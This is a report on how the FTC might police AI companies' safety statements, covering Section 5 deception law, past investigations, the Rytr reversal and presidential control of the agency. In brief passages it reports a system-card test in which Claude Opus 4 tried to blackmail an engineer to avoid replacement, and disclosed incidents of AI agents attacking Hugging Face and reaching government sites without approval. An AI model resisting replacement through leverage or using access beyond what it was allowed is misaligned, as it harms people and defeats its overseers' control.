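# The Federal Trade Commission and the Safety Claims of AI Companies

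## The FTC's powers and the safety statements AI companies make

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US government's main consumer-protection agency. In 2026 it opened an investigation into whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have broken Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Congress passed the Act in 1914 and extended it to the deception of consumers in 1938. Section 5 does not mention AI, but it can apply to an AI company's claim that a model is safe, just as it applies to a claim that a mouthwash prevents colds, because people may act on what a seller tells them about a product. The FTC uses the mouthwash example in its advice to advertisers.

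### An agency that acts after the fact

Congress gave the FTC two jobs, protecting competition and protecting consumers, and its Bureau of Consumer Protection handles most of the work relevant to AI safety claims. The agency has broad jurisdiction, but it lists banks, insurance companies, non-profits, airlines and telecommunications common carriers among the bodies wholly or partly outside it. The FTC therefore has jurisdiction over a company that sells chatbot subscriptions, but probably not over an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models it did not build, even where METR's report and the company's advertisement rely on the same test.

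The FTC Act does not require a company to get approval before it releases or announces an AI model, whereas a drug company needs a licence from the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new medicine. FTC staff will not review drafts either, and the agency tells businesses that it "cannot clear your ads in advance". In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, the FTC called itself a "cop on the beat" that investigates wrongdoing and then sues.

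The FTC waits for AI problems to occur partly by choice. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, told a House committee that on AI it prefers to "address problems as they arise", according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*. Another chairman might act sooner, but none could require an AI company to submit its safety claims for approval, because Congress has not given the agency that power.

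An advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim before publishing it, so an investigator two years later will want to know what evidence the company had on the day of the launch. Tests the company ran afterwards, even if reassuring, do not show what it had then.

The FTC's one forward-looking tool is the power to write trade regulation rules that name particular practices as unfair or deceptive. Anyone who knowingly breaks such a rule owes civil penalties. To write one, the FTC must have reason to believe the practice is prevalent and must offer hearings where interested parties have limited rights to cross-examine. This process is slow for an industry that replaces its products several times a year.

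### Who votes

The FTC has seats for five commissioners, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, generally for seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party. In early December 2026 only two seats are filled, by Ferguson and Commissioner Mark Meador, both Republicans. Commissioners vote on enforcement actions, administrative complaints, settlements, rules and policy statements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Leadership Changes Continue* (2026). Staff can investigate and recommend, but a complaint against an AI company would currently need both men's votes, because a tied vote fails. They have agreed on AI so far, voting 2-0 to put a proposed policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems out for public comment (FTC, 2026).

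A third Republican may join the FTC's two commissioners. On 9 November President Trump nominated Christopher Mufarrige, who has led the Bureau of Consumer Protection since February 2025, and the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on his nomination on 1 December, according to National Law Review's *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee* (2026). If confirmed, he could vote on cases that his own bureau prepared.

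Congress meant the FTC to have some independence from the White House, but most of that independence is gone. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, although the statute let a President remove commissioners only for cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this limit is unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling explicitly overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which the commission's independence had rested. The ruling matters a good deal for predicting FTC cases against AI companies, because a President who wants a case brought or dropped can now remove a commissioner who disagrees.

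### The legal terms

In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) defines deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. A statement, omission or practice is material if it matters to the consumer's decision to buy or use the product. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

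Neither definition mentions intent, so a company may have deceived people even if it sincerely believed its safety claim. A company may also have acted unfairly without making any claim.

The unfairness test is part of the statute. The deception test comes from a policy statement, which is an agency's published account of how it reads the law and is not binding. The FTC issued the statement in 1983 and still builds deception cases on it, so policy statements can have more influence than their nonbinding status suggests. However, they cannot expand the law. Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026) recounts that when the FTC proposed a policy statement on personalised pricing in August 2026, it conceded that Congress had given it no authority to ban the practice entirely.

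A civil investigative demand is the FTC's compulsory request for documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit. Press reports tend to call these subpoenas, as Curi (2026) did in *Scoop*, an October report for Axios that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the Bureau of Consumer Protection sent those demands, they were almost certainly civil investigative demands, because the FTC notes that the bureau may not use subpoenas to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. A subpoena can compel testimony and existing documents, while a civil investigative demand can also require a company to answer questions in writing, such as which tests supported a statement in a launch announcement.

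Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can order companies to provide information for a study of their industry, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In October 2026 it sent 6(b) orders to nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to learn how they set prices for individual customers. It is also conducting a 6(b) study of chatbots. Miller and Swift (2026) report in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* that this study will inform enforcement as well as advice for lawmakers. A company therefore has reason to answer a 6(b) order as carefully as it would a demand in an enforcement case.

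A consent order is a settlement that binds a company to conditions. The company signs without admitting liability and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The commission then takes public comment, normally for thirty days, before it decides whether to make the order final. A consent order is closer to a contract with the government than to a verdict, and it increases the company's legal exposure because each later breach can bring a financial penalty.

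### What AI companies publish about safety and capability

The FTC pays closest attention to advertising claims about health or safety and to claims that consumers would have trouble checking for themselves. An assurance that a chatbot will not help someone build a weapon falls into both categories. AI companies often make such assurances, in documents that vary widely in audience and in how firmly they commit the company.

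Product advertising, the kind of statement closest to the sale, includes launch announcements, sales pages and app-store descriptions, and mostly concerns what a model can do. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, for instance, it promised to put expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands. The FTC considers what a typical consumer would infer from an advertisement as well as its literal words. Advertising a mouthwash with the line "Kills the germs that cause colds" amounts to claiming that it prevents colds, and a company that presents a chatbot as suitable for tax questions implies something about its accuracy, even if it never uses the word. The FTC made a similar point when it announced its proposed statement on AI accuracy, referring to the "explicit and implicit representations" companies make about what their systems are good for.

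AI companies publish both privacy policies and usage policies. A privacy policy describes what the company does with users' conversations and personal data, so an investigator can compare it with the company's actual practices. The FTC was already looking into this in 2023, when it sent OpenAI a 20-page letter asking, among other things, how the company handled personal data, The Indian Express reports. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model, usually including uses that involve weapons or fraud. It is written to bind the customer, but a reader could easily take it as a promise that the company will also watch for misuse and stop it.

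A system card is the report an AI company publishes on a model's tests, abilities and risks. It often includes unflattering findings. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a contrived test in which the model learned that engineers were about to replace it and, in most runs, tried to blackmail one of them. Such disclosures help a company show that it warned people. They also record what the company knew on a given date, which becomes awkward if its marketing at the time made the model sound safer.

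In a safety framework, a company promises to take certain steps if its models reach stated levels of danger. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has revised it since. If a model passes a threshold of ability in cyberattacks, for example, the company will apply stronger security or hold back release. Because such promises are conditional, a framework is harder to judge than a privacy policy. Rewriting a promise about future conduct does not make the original a lie, so it is more useful to ask what the company was doing, and what it intended, while the promise stood.

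Benchmark scores are results on standardised tests, and companies usually print them in a table beside their competitors' results. A score can be accurate and still leave a false impression. In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models with a high rating on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people choose between two anonymous answers. That rating was for a version tuned for conversation, which differed from the model developers could download. Meta had labelled that version experimental, but a developer who skimmed past the label would have expected too much of the downloadable model.

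Chief executives also write and speak about the dangers of their own products, which sellers in other industries rarely do. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its development so that safety measures could catch up. He also said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Nobody can check that forecast against a company's files, but executives also make factual claims that can be checked. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, pressing separately for stricter rules, pointed to their companies' recent decisions to pause testing and release of models that had not met safety standards, Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*. Internal records would show which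 models the companies paused, for how long and why.

Public pledges are promises that a company makes to a government or the public, often alongside its rivals. At the White House on 29 September, a group of AI companies signed a voluntary pledge to put safety systems in place against major risks such as cyberattacks and the creation of chemical weapons. Its broad terms leave the companies a lot of discretion over how to comply. OpenAI had made a narrower pledge on 16 September, when it published a framework for disclosing incidents in which its systems misbehave. It promised to prioritize transparency even when an incident's importance was still unclear, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*, a Bulgarian newspaper report that draws on Reuters. An outsider who learned of an unreported incident could compare it with that promise.

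### Why the matter came up in 2026

For several years, mostly researchers studied the gap between these documents and events. Then companies that had published promises of control began to report losing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Other companies, including Anthropic, followed with similar disclosures. In September OpenAI added that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It said they had seen only public information and had compromised nothing. The models in these incidents were AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a code interpreter to take actions over many steps. The FTC had taken the first steps in its investigation before the July disclosure,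 according to a person with knowledge of the inquiry cited in a report carried by The Indian Express. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September without saying whether the agency had found any violation.

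## The FTC's policy on AI companies from 2023 to late 2026

The FTC would probably sue an AI company over a specific false statement about safety if the White House did not object, but probably not merely because someone could misuse its model to do harm. These judgments are based on the agency's actions since 2023, under two chairs with very different views of AI. Neither has really been tested, because the FTC has repeatedly demanded information from OpenAI over that period but has announced no case against it.

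### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

In July 2023, under its Democratic chair Lina Khan, the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand. A Reuters report in The Star, *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023), called it the strongest regulatory threat the company had yet faced. Outsiders rarely see such documents, but The Washington Post published this one, and K-12 Dive counted 49 multipart requests in it.

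The FTC investigated whether OpenAI had mishandled privacy and data security or engaged in "deceptive practices relating to risks of harm to consumers, including reputational harm". Akin's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023) quotes that phrase from the FTC's demand. Reputational harm covered false statements a chatbot may make about a real person.

Much of the demand concerned advertising. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists requests for every advertisement or public statement about the capabilities, accuracy or validity of OpenAI's products, everything the company had told people about their limitations and risks, and any research on how well consumers understood them. The FTC also asked how OpenAI assessed a model's risks before release, and whether it had received complaints about the harms it had listed as "safety challenges" in GPT-4's system card.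 With those answers, an investigator could compare what OpenAI advertised with what it knew and what its customers believed. The FTC could use nearly the same requests in a case about safety claims today.

Republicans objected early. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), Senator Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican, warned Khan of a "disturbing potential to chill free speech" and gave her until 25 September to explain how she understood the FTC's authority over AI.

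The FTC has never announced an outcome of this investigation of OpenAI. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* cautioned at the time that many FTC investigations end without enforcement, and that the agency only sometimes publishes a letter when it closes one. The staff may have closed this one, left it dormant or merged it into the 2026 investigation. A closing letter would not have meant the FTC had found that OpenAI obeyed the law.

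In January 2024, Khan's FTC also began studying the ties between AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and the technology giants that had invested billions of dollars in them (O'Brien, 2024, *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*). That study, however, was about competition.

### The AI Action Plan and the companion-chatbot study

President Trump signed an executive order in his first week back in office that made American dominance in AI federal policy. The White House followed it in July 2025 with an AI Action Plan that gave the FTC two instructions, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The FTC was to review every investigation begun under the previous administration to make sure that none advanced "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It was also to review its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and,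 where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that had the same effect.

The White House did not define "undue burden." The 2023 investigation of OpenAI clearly fell within the review, but nobody outside the government knows whether the review ended the investigation. Reed Smith's *America's AI Action Plan* warned at the time that the instructions could change how the FTC handled deceptive marketing claims about AI.

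However, the instructions covered only past FTC actions and left the agency free to open new investigations. The plan also recommends that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations (structured tests of what an AI system does and how reliably) when they apply existing law to AI. This could help the FTC in cases about safety claims, because the agency could test a company's claim itself instead of relying on the company's results.

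The FTC still questioned AI companies about safety. In September 2025 it sent 6(b) orders about companion chatbots, which behave like a friend or confidant, to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Anthropic did not receive one. The FTC asked how the companies tested for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, how they made money from users' engagement, and how they enforced their own age limits and rules. The commissioners approved the orders 3-0. Ferguson, by then chairman, called protecting children online a top priority and said in the same statement that the United States must keep its lead in the industry.

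Some of the questions resemble those of 2023. The FTC asked what companies told users, in advertising and elsewhere, about their chatbots' features, intended audience and possible negative effects. It also asked companies to tell its staff if they had already supplied the same information under an earlier order or civil investigative demand. OpenAI's answers from 2023 may therefore still be useful to the agency.

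### The Rytr reversal

Three months after it sent those orders, the FTC vacated its consent order against Rytr, one of Khan's AI cases. Rytr sells an AI writing tool that had a feature for drafting customer reviews and testimonials. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* recounts that in September 2024 the FTC alleged the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews in bulk. The agency did not accuse Rytr of lying about its product. Rytr settled and agreed not to sell any service for generating reviews. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, then the two Republican commissioners, dissented, and the outgoing Democratic majority made the order final in December 2024.

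On 22 December 2025 Ferguson and Meador set the order aside. This was the agency's first action on the AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The commissioners' reasoning, in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, is the fullest account of which AI cases the current commission considers unlawful.

Khan's FTC had relied partly on a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company breaks Section 5 if it hands others the means to mislead the public. Ferguson and Meador identified three situations in which courts or the commission had accepted this theory:

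- A supplier writes deceptive marketing material and gives it to sellers, who use it on consumers. Rytr had written no such material itself, and the complaint did not identify a single fake review that a customer had actually published.
- The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's tool had honest uses, such as producing a first draft that a real customer could edit.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to break the law. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew they were using them to deceive anyone.

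Khan's FTC had also called the review feature unfair. Ferguson and Meador replied that the complaint showed no actual or likely injury to consumers and had not properly weighed the benefits. They repeated Ferguson's argument from his 2024 dissent that the theory against Rytr would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and billboards.

The commissioners then turned to the phrase from the Action Plan. They argued that an order that corrects no violation protects nobody, so any burden it places on AI innovation is undue. This argument was narrower than the headlines suggested, because it depended on their conclusion that the case was unsound. Ferguson and Meador did not claim that the FTC should drop a sound case because it might slow AI development.

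Their reasoning also does not rule out a better-prepared complaint. If investigators could show that customers had published fake reviews and that the seller knew it, the third situation might apply even on Ferguson's view. An AI company that monitors its users for misuse and keeps records of what it finds would have more trouble denying knowledge than Rytr did. No court has reviewed the reversal, and nobody argued against it because Rytr consented.

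### False claims and dangerous tools

Lawyers who advise AI companies have interpreted the FTC's actions fairly consistently. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) describes the FTC as wanting to rule out cases that rest mainly on speculation about what customers might do with a product. Holland & Knight calls this a "dual approach", in which the FTC brings fewer cases over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about them. The firm cites a recent settlement over "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly used overheard conversations to target people but in fact resold email lists.

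The commissioners endorsed this distinction. In the Rytr order, they wrote that companies that deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI should be held accountable, "as the FTC has done and will continue to do". They cited the agency's order against DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer". Reed Smith's worry about AI marketing cases has therefore not come true so far.

Safety claims remain open to FTC enforcement, although they often concern what a tool can do. Suppose a chatbot gives a user instructions for making a poison. Under the reasoning in Rytr, the FTC would not sue simply because the chatbot could do this. If the company had advertised that its chatbot refuses such requests, and its own tests showed that it often complied, the FTC could sue over the advertisement. A company that had promised nothing would be in a stronger legal position with the same chatbot,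 which gives companies some reason to promise less.

It is harder to judge how long this policy will last. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* reports that the FTC reopened more orders in 2025 than in any earlier year and concludes that settled precedents have become less reliable. It also notes that a further executive order, number 14365 of December 2025, required the FTC to issue a policy statement on AI. The commission's July 2026 proposal on the accuracy of AI systems treats undisclosed steering of a model's answers as possible deception, so the FTC may be broadening what it counts as a false claim even as it retreats elsewhere.

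### Ferguson's position in September 2026

After the summer's disclosures about AI agents, Ferguson had to explain how the FTC, which had just declined to blame toolmakers, would treat a tool that broke into other companies' systems. He did so at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he was chairman. In his view, AI agents do not break loose with desires of their own. He said that companies had sometimes described them that way, but that later reviews of the audit trails showed the systems had been following instructions.

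He also said that the United States should use its existing legal tools. He suggested, for example, that the FTC's authority to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

In *A view from DC*, an opinion column for an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan compared these remarks with the Rytr dissent of two years earlier. The two positions can be reconciled because Ferguson places responsibility on whoever gave the instruction. Rytr's customers decided what to do with the reviews, whereas in the incidents companies have disclosed from their own testing, the AI company set the agents running and gave the instruction.

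His rule is less helpful once customers are involved. If a customer tells an agent to break into a bank, the customer looks like the responsible party and the developer looks rather like Rytr. If a customer gives a harmless instruction and the agent breaks into something while carrying it out, the fact that someone gave the tool an instruction does not settle who is responsible. Ferguson's account of the audit trails doesn't settle it either. An agent may be pursuing its assigned goal by a route that nobody approved, which would explain why OpenAI called its models' contact with government websites unexpected. This dispute matters less in a Section 5 case, since neither deception nor unfairness requires intent. If a company advertised reliable controls over its agents, that claim was true or false regardless of what the agents were "trying" to do.

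Ferguson had been blunter ten days earlier, at Georgetown University, about companies that ask for regulation. Amodei had just called for a slowdown and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival companies could discuss safety. Ferguson did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said that companies set off "all of my alarm bells" when they want Washington to give them both new rules and relief from antitrust law. He thought the companies were seeking barriers to entry that would protect them from competitors.

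Some others agreed with him. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, accused the large companies of trying to write the rules for everyone. Several antitrust experts thought a waiver was unnecessary because the authorities had already said that competitors may share cybersecurity information. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for one, although his company was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

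Ferguson doubts that companies that warn of catastrophe are entirely sincere, which could affect how the FTC reads safety statements. He therefore has a reason to ask for the internal documents behind their warnings as well as those behind their reassurances. Even if a warning were false, it would be much harder to prove that it deceived a consumer about a purchase.

### The President and the White House accord

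Trump has taken a similar view of new rules. The Indian Express reports that in late September he wrote on Truth Social that he would "only encourage AI" and that the Department of Justice and other law-enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". The administration thus answers calls for AI legislation with enforcement of existing law. An FTC investigation is compatible with its opposition to regulation and gives it an example of enforcement to cite.

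The voluntary pledge of 29 September is formally called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it alongside six of the technology executives he hosted that day: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Ferguson was present, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

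IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* lists the commitments in the one-page accord. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and after release, and have controls against cyber, biological and chemical threats and against models gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them independently. A committee of independent directors is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

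Nobody can sue to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. He told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. The signatories said it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

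The accord may be more useful to the FTC than its legal status suggests. The signatories wrote that the steps would give their customers and the public confidence that the technology was working as intended. If a signatory then told customers that it was honouring the accord but had no outside auditor, the FTC could treat that statement like any other false claim. Several of the commitments are easy to check, such as having a committee of independent directors oversee safety controls, whereas it is harder to settle whether controls are "robust". The day after the signing, news organisations reported that the FTC was investigating AI companies.

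### Presidential control

At Georgetown, Ferguson said that President Trump would set AI policy for the federal government. For most of the past ninety years, an FTC chairman could have objected that Congress had made the commission independent of the president.

Trump ended that independence in practice before the courts did. He dismissed Alvaro Bedoya, the other Democratic commissioner, at the same time as Slaughter. The statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. He wrote to them that their continued service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. Both sued. Bedoya later resigned to look for other work, and the district court dismissed his claims as moot but held that Slaughter was entitled to return to her job. The appeals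 court declined to suspend that ruling, but the Supreme Court suspended it and took the case (Mayer Brown, 2026).

Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* covers the heads of all agencies that exercise executive power, not just the FTC, as Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains. Roberts accepted that some offices Congress creates do not carry executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). AI companies are therefore unlikely to face a more independent regulator at another federal agency.

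The FTC was already following the White House on AI before the Supreme Court ruled. Ferguson and Meador cancelled the Rytr order on the basis of the Action Plan six months before the decision, which mainly removes the FTC's ability to resist the White House.

Having no Democratic commissioners also makes the agency harder to predict. The Republican dissents in Rytr in 2024 showed AI companies what a Republican commission would do, and a year later the commission, by then under Republican control, cancelled the order. Nobody is now writing dissents that would show how a Democratic commission might treat AI companies. Mufarrige, whom Trump has nominated to a third seat, is unlikely to write any. When the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, he said that condemning a technology for its potential misuse was "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty", according to Mondaq's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC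 Final Order*.

Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task force, which seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Nobody has reported that the White House ordered or restrained the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. But Trump regards AI as a race with China, and if he decided that a lawsuit against either company would hurt the US in that race, he could stop it by replacing the commissioners who must approve it.

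## Deciding which statements count as claims to consumers

To bring a deception case against an AI company, the FTC's lawyers must first establish what the company told consumers. The agency's guidance on food advertising describes this as the first step of a deception case. This is harder with AI companies because they write many of their safety statements for researchers, journalists and governments. A case over a false statement can therefore fail because the statement doesn't count as a claim to consumers.

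### The three parts of the deception test

The FTC (1983) set out its test in a letter to the chairman of a House committee, drawing on its own past decisions and court rulings. Two commissioners dissented. Fair (2019) notes that a federal appeals court later cited the letter with approval in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992).

First, there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to show that the company actually misled or injured anyone. It considers the advertisement or sale as a whole, so a company can mislead people through layout, images or omissions. Failing to provide a promised service can also be deceptive.

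Second, the FTC takes the viewpoint of consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. A seller is not liable for every misunderstanding, such as the FTC's example of a person who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most people do not share it, and if a statement has two reasonable meanings, the seller is liable for the false one. When a company addresses a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would respond, so it would judge a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know. By the same reasoning, it should expect more understanding from software developers reading technical documentation than from teenagers seeing a chatbot advertisement.

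Third, the statement must be material, meaning it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct towards it. The FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which mattered only to people who already owned the car. With an AI product, that conduct might be what people type into a chatbot or whether they let an AI agent use their email account.

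The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It also presumes this of claims that significantly involve health or safety, although the company can offer evidence to the contrary. One of the cases behind this rule concerned Firestone's tyres, where the danger was to the customer. Many AI safety statements concern dangers to everyone, such as a stranger using the model to build a weapon, and it is unclear whether the presumption covers these. The 1983 letter extends it to other areas "with which the reasonable consumer would be concerned", which might include such dangers. A company could answer with a survey showing that its subscribers chose the product for its price and quality and never thought about weapons.

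### Express claims, implied claims, half-truths and puffery

An express claim states a fact outright, so its meaning is clear from its words. An implied claim is something consumers reasonably infer. For example, the Listerine label printed "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line that mentioned colds and sore throats, and the FTC based its interpretation on that placement. When the inference is less obvious, the agency looks for surveys, expert opinion or consumer testimony. It presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the company intended it, so an AI company's marketing plans can be important evidence.

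A half-truth is an accurate statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Suppose a company announces that its model refused 99% of requests for help with making weapons, but does not mention that it tested only blunt requests and that the model usually complied when they were reworded. The announcement is deceptive even though the percentage is correct. But a company does not have to publish everything that consumers would find useful. The FTC asks whether the missing information is needed to keep the company's statement from misleading them.

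Disclaimers help less than companies tend to hope. The FTC holds that many people read only the headline, so accurate text further down may not correct a misleading one. Listerine's advertisements admitted that the product did not prevent colds absolutely but promised fewer of them, and the FTC found that the admission did not correct the misleading impression. A line under a chat window warning that the model can make mistakes would probably not correct an advertisement that called the model's medical answers reliable. Fine print is more acceptable for minor qualifications.

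Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary consumers do not take it seriously, and the FTC generally does not challenge it. In a 1972 decision on Pfizer, the FTC described it as a kind of statement that nobody would expect to be documented. Context can turn the same words into a claim. When a seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected the puffery defence because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

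The FTC usually does not challenge an opinion if consumers understand whose it is and how limited it is, but it may do so if the speaker does not honestly hold the opinion or misrepresents the basis for it. The FTC also generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because people are entitled to rely on experts. An AI company knows far more about its own model than its customers do, so adding "we believe" to an assurance of safety gives the company limited protection.

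### When a company's statement is commercial speech

The First Amendment also limits which statements the FTC can act against. The government may ban false or misleading commercial speech. If it restricts other speech because of its content, it must show that the restriction is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Courts protect even some false statements in political debate, so that fear of a lawsuit does not keep people silent. The FTC (2016) therefore limited its policy on disguised advertisements to commercial speech. To decide what is commercial, it traditionally uses factors from its 1988 decision on R.J. Reynolds, a tobacco company that published an advertisement in the form of an essay about smoking and heart disease.

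At its core, commercial speech proposes a sale, but companies often mix sales talk with information or argument. The Supreme Court considered such a mixture in *Bolger v. Youngs* (1983), a case about pamphlets that a condom manufacturer wanted to mail. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp*, Justice Thurgood Marshall identified three characteristics that together strongly supported treating the pamphlets as commercial speech: their advertising content, their reference to a specific product and the sender's economic motive. None of these is sufficient alone, and the Court did not say that all three were necessary. The manufacturer still won, because a federal ban on mailing the pamphlets went further than the government's interests required.

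The case most like a dispute over AI safety reports is *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), decided by the California Supreme Court. In the 1990s, news organisations and campaigners alleged that factories making Nike's shoes in Asia underpaid and abused their workers. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said, among other things, that the workers earned on average double the local minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued under the state's consumer-protection laws, claiming the statements were false. Two lower courts dismissed the case because they considered the statements part of a public debate.

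The California Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three, based on the speaker, the audience and the content. Nike sold goods and was addressing buyers, including through reporters who would repeat its statements. Those statements were claims of fact about Nike's own operations and, according to Kasky, were meant to protect sales. The majority reasoned that a company can easily check facts about its own business, and that its wish for profit will keep it speaking even if it can be sued for lying. Nike's views on globalisation, or on how far companies should answer for foreign factories, remained fully protected. Justice Ming Chin dissented, arguing that Nike's critics could safely make factual mistakes while Nike could not, which handicapped one side of the debate.

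The case never produced a national rule. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear it but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it, as *Nike v. Kasky and the Definition of Commercial Speech* recounts, and the parties settled. No court decided whether Nike's statements were false. *Commercial Speech and the First Amendment in the 21st Century* (2008) describes the California test as a departure from *Bolger*, so the FTC could not count on a federal court to adopt it.

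The FTC has a better precedent of its own, which the California judges cited. In 1977 a federal appeals court let the agency act against an egg-industry association that had denied there was scientific evidence linking eggs to heart disease. The association argued that it was answering public attacks on eggs, but the court said the government's power over false advertising could not depend on how important the issue was. This reasoning arguably fits an AI company's safety report better than it fit Nike's letters, because the report describes the product on sale, while Nike was defending how its suppliers treated their workers.

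### A "safe" or "secure" tagline

A tagline is plainly commercial speech aimed at potential customers, so the dispute will be about whether it means anything definite. When Anthropic launched its assistant, Claude, in March 2023, it described Claude as based on research into training "helpful, honest, and harmless AI systems", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026). The phrase literally describes the aim of the research, but a consumer might still conclude that Claude was harmless.

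An FTC lawyer would argue that companies put "safe" in advertisements only because it sells, and that the agency has demanded more accuracy about safety than about any other subject. The company would reply that "safe" on its own is puffery, since everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes and no one could say which test would prove the word wrong. The company probably has the stronger argument when the word appears alone, but that changes when the context gives it a specific meaning. An app that promises to be "safe for kids" implies that the company has done something to keep sexual or violent material away from children. "Secure", on a sales page for banks, implies protections that an engineer could inspect.

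### A privacy-policy promise

Suppose a company promises in its privacy policy not to train its models on customers' conversations. This is the easiest of the six statements to judge, because the promise is an express claim to users about how the company will treat them, and company records will show whether it kept its word.

The company might point out that hardly anyone reads privacy policies. This is probably true, but the FTC presumes that an express claim is material, so the company would need good evidence that its users did not care what happened to their conversations. A better defence would rely on the policy's wording. If the policy allowed the company to keep conversations for "safety research" and the company used them to train a filter, it and the FTC could reasonably disagree about whether it had broken the promise.

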